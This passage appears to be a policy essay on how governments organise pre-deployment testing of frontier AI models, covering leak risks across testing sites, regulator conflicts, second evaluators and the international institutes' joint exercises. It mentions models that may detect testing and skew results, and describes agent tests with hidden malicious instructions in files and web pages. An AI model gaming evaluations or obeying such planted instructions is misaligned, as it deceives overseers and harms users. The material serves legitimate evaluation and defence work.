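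In September, the White House asked companies to keep new models from the British institute. An official said the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models, according to *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026). Leaks were not the main worry, so even an institute that had never leaked anything would have had to wait. After Washington relented, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he was "very confident" of testing the latest models. Stan reports that he also said a country reliant on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

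Putting everything in one institute therefore doesn't guarantee a government access to foreign models. A single trusted counterpart probably helps, but it can't override an order from the developer's own government to withhold access.

### More nodes, more leaks

One argument for a single institute is that each additional site holding sensitive material adds its own chance of a leak. If each of n sites independently has a chance p of a leak in a given year (say 2 per cent, an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

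| Sites | Chance of at least one leak |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% |
| 2 | 4.0% |
| 5 | 9.6% |
| 10 | 18.3% |

The security argument for centralization is good if every site holds a full copy of a model's weights. A thief needs only one copy, so the risk of theft is about nine times as high with ten sites as with one. Each secure site also costs money, so a government should keep such copies to a minimum.

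But some sites are less secure than others. Suppose nine of the ten have a 1 per cent chance of a leak and the tenth has a 10 per cent chance. The chance of at least one leak is then 17.8 per cent, nearly the same as before. Removing one of the good sites would lower it to 17.0 per cent, and removing the bad one would lower it to 8.6 per cent. A government with this network should therefore worry more about finding the weak site than about how many sites it has.

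The sites also do not need to hold the same material. Suppose all of a country's dangerous findings together are worth 100 points to an attacker, and leaking the same finding twice adds nothing.

| Arrangement | Chance of any leak | Loss from one leak | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One site holds everything | 2% | 100 | 2 |
| Ten sites each hold a different tenth | 18.3% | 10 | 2 |
| Ten sites each hold everything | 18.3% | 100 | 18.3 |

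Dividing the findings among several institutions makes a leak more likely, but each leak exposes less, and the average loss stays the same. A government that fears one disaster more than several small embarrassments should prefer to divide the findings. This works for findings on separate subjects, such as pathogens and cyberattacks, but not for a single attack method if an expert could guess the second half from the first.

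The assumption that leaks are independent is also doubtful. If ten sites run the same software, one flaw could expose them all. Leaks would then tend to happen in the same year, so the chance of at least one would be lower than 18 per cent, but ten could happen together.

The calculation also counts only sites, but people leak secrets too. If 200 testers each have a one in 10,000 chance of leaking something, the chance of a leak is about 2 per cent whether they work in one building or ten. The risk to each finding then depends on how many people can read it. A large institute where everyone can open every file may be less safe than a network where only six people can open each one.

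The risk of adding a tester also depends on who already has the model. If each of 100 organisations had an independent 2 per cent chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be 87 per cent, and another organisation would raise that by only about 0.3 percentage points. The true risk from an organisation that only sends a model questions is surely far below 2 per cent. But one more government tester adds little risk to a model with a hundred outside users, and considerably more when nobody outside the company has seen it.

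There is little evidence about real leaks from testing sites. Hacklido's *Anthropic Opens the Door for European Cyber Defense* mentions unconfirmed reports that outsiders may have reached a Mythos testing environment through a contractor. Anthropic said it was investigating the reports. If they are right, the weak point was a supplier, and a single institute has suppliers too. A large budget does not make a site safe either, since the British institute that had the July incident is the best-funded body of its kind.

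### When a regulator is part of the network

A company may worry more about what an honest official will do with its information than about theft. This is a particular problem for a virtual institute, because the existing organisations it draws on already have other duties.

In Germany's first phase, the main worry is BNetzA's role under the EU's AI Act. Pralle and colleagues describe how a developer might voluntarily tell the institute about a weakness in its model, and BNetzA might learn of it. BNetzA can then ask the European Commission to use its powers over general-purpose models, if BNetzA needs this for its own market supervision and the request is proportionate. The developer could end up under investigation because of information it offered to help with a test. The BSI has its own enforcement powers in information security.

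The BSI has said that the German institute will do no regulatory work. That helps, but a developer may still ask what agency staff can do with what they learned at the institute once they return to their regular work. Pralle and colleagues would therefore give the two agencies only general findings, with no details about any one developer.

This separation would be hard to maintain when only one company has a model with a certain ability. If the institute reports that a frontier model can now break into a well-defended network without help, everyone in the field will know which model it means. The separation could also put the public at risk, because the regulator would lack the details when it might need to act. A sensible rule would let the institute give the regulator specific information about an immediate danger, and would define such a danger before any developer shares a model. Some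 developers might share less under that rule, but they would know what they were agreeing to.

It is unclear how much developers act on this fear. The British institute has no power to punish anyone, yet Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from it. Staying out of enforcement may help an institute gain access, but it may not be enough.

Britain could soon face the German problem. Narayan has defended voluntary testing but declined to rule out a law, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. If Parliament wanted a power to block releases, it could give that power to another body and let the institute supply evidence under agreed rules. Keeping the two jobs in separate organisations would protect access that combining them would endanger. A new institute would avoid the problem only if the government gave it no enforcement duties, and a network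 of universities would also avoid it.

### Findings that never reach the people who need them

Keeping information secret can also do harm. In January 2000 the CIA knew that Khalid al-Mihdhar, a member of al-Qaeda, had an American visa. By March it had learned that his companion Nawaf al-Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. The government did not put either man on its watchlist until late August 2001, less than three weeks before both took part in the attacks of 11 September.

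The 9/11 Commission reported in 2004 that intelligence agencies risked penalties for sharing too much information but not for sharing too little. It compared the system to an old hub-and-spoke computer network in which each agency kept its own database, and it wanted agencies to be able to search each other's databases. So a hub can keep secrets well and still fail if its staff don't know who needs the information.

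Intelligence services often share material under originator control, which bars recipients from passing it on without the supplier's permission. A service will share more if it can decide where its information goes next. In 2010 the British government argued in the Court of Appeal that publishing a seven-paragraph summary of American intelligence about Binyam Mohamed, a former prisoner at Guantánamo Bay, would damage the trust behind such sharing. It lost and released the summary.

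But the originator may not know who needs the information. Suppose an American developer lets the British institute test a model, and the testers find that it can break into a type of banking software. The institute tells the BSI, which wants to warn German banks. Under originator control, the BSI has to ask the institute for permission, and the institute may have to ask the developer. If each takes three days to answer, the banks wait six days for the warning, even though nobody has refused. A network inside one country could have the same delays if every centre controlled its own findings.

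In the United States, the director of the National Security Agency has similar control over the results of the classified cyber tests. Prominent organisations on the left and right have asked the administration to publish its AI security framework, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

Sharing widely also has dangers, and a government can easily swing between sharing too little and sharing too much. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an American soldier, gave WikiLeaks more than 250,000 diplomatic cables from a classified network open to a very large number of people. The State Department then cut off that network's access to its cable database.

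A testing centre that sends its best findings to a hub and hears nothing back may become slow to send more. Something similar happened in public health in 2007, when Indonesia stopped sending samples of the H5N1 bird flu virus to the World Health Organization's laboratories because companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians might not be able to afford. In 2011, the organization's members adopted a framework that linked sharing samples to receiving a share of the benefits.

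The people at risk often need only the conclusion. On 15 April 2026, eight days after Anthropic announced Mythos, two British ministers warned businesses about it in an open letter, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026). According to the law firm Wiggin, the letter cited the institute's finding that Mythos was "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any earlier model. The ministers alerted businesses to the need for better defences without giving attackers instructions.

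The American commission similarly recommended that each intelligence report begin with the version that can be shared most widely, with further details available on request and a record of who asked. To avoid negotiating a warning during an emergency, an AI safety institute could agree with developers in advance that it may always share a short version giving the type of danger, the systems affected and what to do about it.

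### Spreading the work without spreading the secrets

Tiered access applies this idea to a whole network. A network of AI testers could sort its material into three levels, much as COG-UK did:

| Level | What it covers | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Methods, general findings, most results from open-weight models | Everyone |
| Members | Scores and settings for unreleased models, weaknesses described without the method | Named staff at each centre |
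| Restricted | Working attacks, classified knowledge, access to unreleased models | The few people working on that test |

The restricted level need not be at the hub. A dangerous finding about pathogens may be best held at the centre that employs the biologists. But someone has to choose the level for each finding, and a cautious official will usually choose the highest, since nobody gets into trouble for restricting too much. Lowering the level by default after a fixed period, unless someone gives a reason to keep it, would help.

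Testers can also work on the developer's computers, so that the weights never leave the company and ten centres can run tests without making ten copies. Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) describes a comparable arrangement for defenders, in which verified teams can use Mythos 5.2 through AWS GovCloud, Amazon's cloud service for American government work.

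The disadvantage of testing on the developer's machines is that the developer may be able to see the questions. It could train later models to do well on them, and a question based on classified knowledge would reveal some of that knowledge to the company. Using the hub's computers avoids this if the developer agrees to install the model there, but then the hub holds the weights and becomes a more attractive target. The developer's machines are probably good enough for a cyber test with ordinary tasks, but a government will want to use its own for a test built on secret intelligence about weapons.

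The most detailed design comes from Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*. Their paper, from May, is about a leading machine learning conference, where researchers sometimes claim that a frontier model is safe enough without publishing the evidence. It proposes three levels of disclosure:

- public, where authors release everything needed to repeat the test;
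- controlled, where a confidential panel examines the evidence and the public gets a summary;
- restricted, where even the panel can't see the evidence, and the authors may not use it to claim that a model is below a danger threshold.

The last rule is a good one for governments too. A centre that can't show its evidence to any outsider may be right, but a minister should give its claim less weight.

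Vishwarupe and colleagues propose reviewing controlled evidence through a federation of secure hosts, such as national AI safety institutes, the nonprofit METR and university laboratories. The conference's senior committee would send each paper to the host with the most relevant expertise, so a claim about pathogens would go to an institute with biologists. Reviewers would work on the host's systems, make no local copies and leave a record of what they opened. The panel would then publish a statement of 200 to 500 words on whether the evidence supports the claim.

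This largely keeps the risk of a leak from growing with the number of hosts, because each piece of evidence goes to only one. If each host has a 2 per cent risk of leaking, a given paper's evidence has a 2 per cent chance of leaking whether the federation has three members or ten. If no host is a clear match, two review the paper together, and the chance rises to about 4 per cent.

Vishwarupe and colleagues prefer a federation because a single host could run out of capacity, lack the right experts, lose its funding or change with a new government. The last worry was justified, because the American institute lost its ability to speak publicly a month after they listed it as a possible host.

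They also concede several ways in which their design could fail:

- Hosts may apply different standards. The conference's own panel would audit a sample of their statements and publish how well they agree.
- Authors may look for the most lenient host. The committee, and not the authors, would therefore choose.
- Hosts may drop out until one remains, which would turn the federation back into a centralized system. A review in the third year would decide whether to recruit more hosts or scale the scheme back.
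- Reviewers may be too close to the companies, because few people are qualified. Panel members would serve fixed terms and stand aside if they had recently worked with the authors.

The remedy for close ties may be the hardest to carry out. Anyone who had written a paper with one of the authors in the past five years would have to stand aside, and in a field this small that could remove the people who understand the test best. A pilot would also cover at most five papers per conference cycle and take 200 to 300 hours of the panel's time. That is workable for checking published claims, but too slow for a government that has two weeks before a release and can't wait for a conference committee to assign a host.

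Researchers who want the prestige of a NeurIPS paper also have more incentive than developers to accept the host that the committee chooses. A developer with an unreleased model gains much less from an evaluation and can decline. A government that wanted to use this design for pre-deployment tests would therefore have to agree on the list of hosts with developers beforehand, which would give developers some say over who examines their models.

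## Second evaluators: independent checks and joint testing

A second evaluator gives the developer more work and creates another place from which a model could leak, but it may find something the first one missed. Simple arithmetic helps in judging how valuable that is.

### One evaluator or two

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares two ways for fallible reviewers to decide which projects go ahead. In a polyarchy, any one reviewer can approve a project, while in a hierarchy every reviewer must approve it. A polyarchy approves more good projects and more bad ones, so it does better relative to a hierarchy when most proposed projects are good and worse when most are bad.

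A government with two evaluators faces the same choice. Suppose, using invented figures, that each evaluator finds a dangerous capability in 70 per cent of the models that have one and raises a false alarm for 5 per cent of safe models, and that their mistakes are independent.

| Rule | Dangerous capabilities found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One evaluator | 70% | 5% |
| Two, act if either raises an alarm | 91% | 9.75% |
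| Two, act only if both do | 49% | 0.25% |
| Three, act if at least two do | 78% | 0.7% |

The 91 per cent is 1 − 0.3², because a danger now goes undetected only if both evaluators miss it. In Sah and Stiglitz's terms, this rule is a polyarchy for raising alarms, because either evaluator can raise one, and a hierarchy for approving releases, because both must clear the model.

If ten of every hundred models are dangerous, the second evaluator finds about two more of them and causes about four more false alarms. Leaving aside its budget, the second evaluator is worth having if missing a dangerous model does more than about twice as much harm as a false alarm. If only one model in a hundred is dangerous, missing it has to do more than about 22 times as much harm. Missing a model that could help someone make a pathogen would easily meet either condition. False alarms also do fairly little harm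 in this field, because the testers can repeat the run or show the developer what they found.

A government could save money by asking the second evaluator to test only the models that the first one flagged as dangerous, which would be 11 or 12 out of a hundred. But this amounts to requiring both evaluators to agree that a model is dangerous, so it finds nothing that the first evaluator missed. To catch missed dangers, someone also has to retest the models that seemed safe.

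The result also changes if the two evaluators have to share one budget. If each then finds only 50 per cent of the dangers, the pair finds 75 per cent, barely more than the single evaluator did. If each finds less than about 45 per cent, the pair finds fewer dangers than the single evaluator. This is likely in a small country that can hardly staff one good team.

### When evaluators make the same mistakes

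Independence is the most doubtful assumption in this example. Two institutes may use the same public test questions, the same software and the same AI model to mark the answers. If the model being tested can detect testing, it may also skew both institutes' results in the same way.

If the two evaluators each find 70 per cent of dangers, the chance that both miss a given danger is 0.09 + 0.21ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their misses. If each finds 50 per cent, the chance is 0.25 + 0.25ρ.

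| Correlation between misses | Found by two at 70% each | Found by two at 50% each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 75% |
| 0.2 | 87% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 80.5% | 62.5% |
| 1 | 70% | 50% |

The last column shows the pair of evaluators that share one budget. At a correlation of 0.2, the pair does no better than a single evaluator at 70 per cent, and at any higher correlation it does worse.

Often an evaluator estimates a quantity, such as the share of cyber tasks a model can complete. Suppose k evaluators each make an estimate with variance σ², and any two estimates have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is

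σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/k].

If the evaluators' errors are uncorrelated, five evaluators reduce the variance to 20 per cent of σ². With a correlation of 0.5, five reduce it only to 60 per cent, and even a thousand could not reduce it below 50 per cent, which two independent evaluators already reach. Adding one evaluator who works differently from the first can therefore be better than adding many who work the same way.

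The formula covers only random error. If every institute gives a model too little computing power, all the estimates will be too low, and their close agreement may make people more confident in them.

A second evaluator can also help estimate how many weaknesses both have missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second. Suppose one team finds 14 weaknesses in a model's safeguards, another finds 12, and eight are on both lists. The estimated total is 14 × 12 ÷ 8, or 21. The teams have found 18 between them, so about three remain. This method also depends on the teams' independence. If they try the same attacks, they will find mostly the same weaknesses, and the estimated number remaining will be close to zero even if many remain.

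### Rival weapons laboratories

The United States has long paid for two laboratories that design nuclear weapons. Los Alamos opened in 1943. Livermore followed in 1952, after the physicists Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence argued that Los Alamos needed a competitor. Livermore's first tests, in 1953, were failures, but within a few years it was designing a warhead small enough for submarine-launched missiles.

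Independent checks became more important after 1992, when the United States stopped nuclear test explosions and designers could no longer find out whether a weapon works by setting one off. Each laboratory's director now reports every year on the condition of the weapons the laboratory designed, and specialists from the other laboratory review those designs using their own computer codes.

This is a useful precedent because the work is extremely secret and the second opinion comes from people with clearance and long experience. The two staffs also have separate careers and take some professional pride in finding each other's mistakes. But both calibrate their codes against the same archive of past explosions, so a misleading old measurement could cause errors at both laboratories. Nobody knows how many flaws a single laboratory would have missed.

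The arrangement is also very expensive, at billions of dollars a year for each laboratory. Each can judge the other's work because it can design a weapon by itself. An AI institute with £10 million a year could not afford a complete rival.

### Split samples and known answers

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the treaty banning chemical weapons, has a cheaper method. It relies on designated laboratories in member countries to analyse the samples its inspectors collect. To become and stay designated, a laboratory must do well in regular proficiency tests, where it has to identify the relevant chemicals in samples without being told what they contain. A laboratory fails if it reports a chemical that isn't there.

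When inspectors bring back a real sample, the OPCW divides it and sends portions to at least two designated laboratories. It adds control samples whose contents it knows. One of these caused a public argument in 2018, after the poisoning of the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England. Russia's foreign minister said that a Swiss laboratory had found traces of BZ, a different chemical agent. The OPCW replied that the substance came from a control sample included to check the laboratory's work.

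A proficiency test can expose an error that every laboratory shares, because the correct answers are already known. If all the laboratories used the same faulty method, their results on a real sample would agree and look convincing, but they would all fail the test.

Governments could test AI evaluators in a similar way. An organiser could train an open-weight model to have a hidden ability and send it to several institutes together with an ordinary copy. Over enough rounds, the results would show how often the institutes find a hidden ability and how often they report one in the ordinary copy. These measured rates could replace invented ones like the 70 and 5 per cent above. They would be rough, because an institute might be worse at finding natural abilities than planted ones.

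Giving two evaluators the same model is harder than giving two laboratories parts of the same chemical sample. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a July 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that the same model can have materially different capabilities depending on which company hosts it. Institutes that want to compare results therefore need the same copy of the weights, or at least a full record of who hosted the model and how.

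### The network of institutes

The body that published this guide is the closest thing governments have to a shared system for testing AI. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* (Jackson, 2024) reports that at the San Francisco launch, the members signed a mission statement and research on AI-generated content received more than $11 million. The ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States.

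The network is a federation of peers, and its purpose has become more technical. In late 2025 it dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The American institute hosted a meeting of members in San Diego that December, and Britain became coordinator for 2026.

In February 2026 the members published their shared view that evaluators should decide what a test is for before running it, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat it, and report how uncertain the results are. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the members had not settled how much to publish when a method could help someone reproduce a dangerous ability, or what to test first when money is short. Canada's institute and France's INESIA later wrote papers on these two questions.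 INESIA advised starting with light tests and running deeper ones only where the light tests show a signal.

The members don't all want the same things from the network. NIST wrote in February that the American institute takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values" and counter authoritarian influence. Values should not affect measurements of what a model can do, but they often affect which behaviour counts as harmful.

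### Three joint exercises

By October 2026 the network had published three joint tests.

| Exercise | Models | Tasks | Who ran models |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 (pilot) | Llama 3.1 405B | Three sets of standard questions | The United States, Britain and Singapore |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in the language tests | Harmful requests in ten languages; cyber tests | Singapore, Britain, Japan and Australia |
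| July 2025 | Two agents in one part, two open-weight models in the other | Fraud and data leaks in nine languages; 119 cyber tasks | Singapore, Britain, France, South Korea, Australia and the EU's AI Office |

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the pilot as a proof of concept, meant to clarify how countries could test models together. In the American part of the pilot, which covered 14 languages, Llama did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili.

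Around the same time, the American and British institutes jointly tested an Anthropic model, as Hersey (2024) noted in *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty*. The network's own exercises have mostly used open-weight models, which any member can run.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second exercise. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts that asked for help with violent crime, other crimes, breaches of privacy or copyright violations, or that tried to trick the model into ignoring its instructions. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages and sent the answers to the other institutes. An AI judge and people who knew the language both marked each answer as acceptable or unacceptable.

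On average across the languages, people accepted 85 per cent of one model's answers and 74 per cent of the other's. Results in every language were within about 10 to 15 per cent of those in English. Protection against trick instructions was the weakest.

Japan and Australia also ran their own tests, in Japanese and Mandarin. They used Singapore's settings on slightly different computing set-ups to see whether the differences affected the results. Repeating tests this way can catch a technical fault at one site, but it can't show whether the prompts and marking rules were sound, because every site used the same ones.

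*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the July 2025 exercise, which moved on to testing agents. It had nine participants because the United States did not take part. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with 156 tasks per language. Some tasks were harmful requests, and others were ordinary requests that led the agent to a file or web page containing a hidden malicious instruction. The agent passed if it refused the harmful requests, ignored the hidden instructions and handled unclear requests safely.

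The better agent passed 46 per cent of the tasks on average, and the other passed 23 per cent. Both rates are far below those of the second exercise, though the models and tasks were different.

Canada's team, which marked the Farsi results, noticed that both agents resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English. The team thought this was mainly because the agents weren't competent enough in Farsi to carry the instructions out, and it expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved. An evaluator that saw only the pass rates might have concluded that the safeguards worked better in Farsi.

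Britain led the cyber part and tested two open-weight models with Australia and the EU's AI Office. The choice of tasks affected the success rate more than anything else the institutes varied. Raising the amount of text the models could process from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (pieces of words) made almost no difference. That may not hold for recent models, which need long runs to show their full cyber abilities.

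### Why results differed

Evaluators disagreed mostly about how to mark an answer. In the second exercise, the AI judge's marks differed from the human markers' on 19 per cent of the Japanese answers and 15 per cent of the Telugu ones. Often the model began with a warning but then gave harmful advice, and the judge marked the answer as safe because of the warning.

Grading agents was harder still. Seah and colleagues used two AI judges, which disagreed with people on between 15 and 41 per cent of the tasks, depending on the judge and the language. One task was to move money from stolen accounts into a personal account, and the judges rated this request as harmless. They were usually more lenient than people, although both were stricter in Mandarin.

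Human reviewers also disagreed. Four Korean reviewers differed significantly on several answers in the second exercise, and the same reviewer sometimes gave an answer a different mark when marking it again. One model gave similar answers in English and French when asked how a rogue agent might disable copyright protection, but only the French marker thought the answer was detailed enough to be useful to an offender. The copyright on T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* has expired in Canada, so a request that was supposed to be illegal was lawful there.

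Such disagreements were still in the minority. Vij and colleagues found that more than 80 per cent of the mismatches between English and another language came from real differences in what the model wrote.

Temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choices are, mattered more in some tests than in others. South Korea tested one agent at 11 temperature levels, with five runs at each, and found no significant difference in safety. In the cyber tests, however, higher temperatures clearly lowered one model's success rate.

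Faulty tasks were another source of error. In one cyber task, the instructions named a file "encrypt.txt" when it was really "encrypt.py", which caused four of one model's ten attempts to fail. Keyword searches found signs of technical trouble in 40 per cent of one model's failed attempts and 13 per cent of the other's. The tasks were still solvable, but both models may have been more capable than their scores suggested. If three institutes had run the same broken task, they would all have underestimated the models, and comparing their scores would not have revealed the fault, which people found by reading the records.

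A few discrepancies also arose when institutes wrote up their results. In the July 2025 exercise, the Canadian team reports the better agent's pass rate in English as 57 per cent, while the French team reports 60. The gap is only about five tasks and may come from treating unclear cases differently. More seriously, the main analysis by Seah and colleagues finds that higher temperatures hurt Model E and not Model F, while their list of key findings says the opposite. The report names 70 contributors from nine participants, but having many contributors is evidently a weak form of checking, because each can assume that somebody else has looked.

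### Who actually evaluated

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) records what each member did in all three exercises. It distinguishes between deciding how a test works and controlling the computers and model access the test needs. An institute that can do only the first depends on someone else to run the tests it designs.

In all three joint exercises, the institutes that led also ran models themselves. Singapore and Britain led at least part of each exercise. Canada and Kenya have no documented runs in any of them. Kenya marked and analysed the Kiswahili answers in the second exercise, and in the third it also wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. Singapore ran those tasks and set the rules for marking them.

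Adan and colleagues point out that the records can't show whether Canada and Kenya wanted this arrangement. Specialising may well have been sensible, since translating tasks takes scarce language skills and a second set of computers would have cost money. An institute may also have run tests that are missing from the records. But an institute that has never run the test itself can't easily repeat it when it doubts the result.

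The AI judges in the third exercise were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India is not a member of the network, and Kenya had no control over the judges, so the people best able to notice the errors had the least power to correct the method. This doesn't prove that the division of work caused the errors.

For most of the second exercise, then, one member ran the models and many graded the results. In the third, six members ran models. Even then, the three institutes in the cyber part first ran a common baseline and then each varied different settings. This was an efficient way to learn about methods, but it left less time for repeating each other's work.

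### Common methods or independent checks

*Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, published by the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes the main aim of the third exercise as improving methods, "not ranking models". The members never claimed that any of these exercises were safety checks. As tests of methods, the exercises did well, because they exposed weak AI judges, poor translations and broken tasks before anyone relied on the results for an important decision.

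The network also changed its methods in response. In the second exercise, markers could see which model they were judging and what the AI judge had decided, and Japan's team recommended hiding this information. In the third, Singapore kept the judges' decisions off the main marking sheet, which made the human marks more independent and took almost no extra effort.

The July 2026 guide continues the work on common methods and covers model tests that software can score automatically. It leaves out attacks on safeguards, most questions specific to agents, and studies of how much a model helps people do something harmful. A missed danger would probably matter most in these areas. AISI wrote after the Seoul meeting that further guidance would pay particular attention to agents.

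Much of the guide's advice would improve any evaluator's work. For example, it recommends that testers adjust their prompts on one set of questions and take the final score from another set they haven't looked at. Otherwise they may fit their prompts to the questions being scored and overstate what the model can do.

The guide's advice that evaluators comparing models should always use the same criteria and the same markers is harder to reconcile with independent checks. Common marking makes scores comparable, but if the common marker is wrong, every institute will be wrong in the same direction. In the formula for averages, common marking reduces each estimate's own error but raises the correlation between estimates. Common software such as Inspect similarly prevents many small mistakes but spreads any that remain.

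The guide also tells evaluators to check early results against the scores that the developer or others have published, and to investigate large differences. This is a good way to discover that a hosting company has served a damaged copy of the model. But people search much harder for errors when a result is surprising than when it matches the published score, so a second evaluator that follows this advice carelessly will bias its results towards the developer's. It would be safer to investigate a sample of the matching results as well.

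An institute can use common and independent methods at different stages. It could first run the standard test, to show that its equipment works and that its scores are comparable with those of others. It could then write its own tasks, choose its own markers and record its conclusion before seeing anyone else's. If two institutes disagree, they can exchange records to find out why. If they publish only a joint report, readers may never learn that they disagreed. The British and American assessment of Kimi K3, for example, gave the public one joint verdict instead of two separate ones that could have been checked against each other.

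The advantage of a foreign institute over a second centre at home is that the same government can't redirect both. The network already provides this advantage for open-weight models. The advantage is much smaller for unreleased models, because the US government can block a foreign institute's access, as it briefly did in September.

Kenya and Canada could also provide independent checks on open-weight models, but they would need their own computers and model access. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant in a joint test get these directly and lead at least one part of the work, including its scoring. This would cost more than having Singapore run everything, and the first results might be worse. The network could measure how much worse by including a model with a planted ability in its next exercise, without telling any of the institutes what the ability was.
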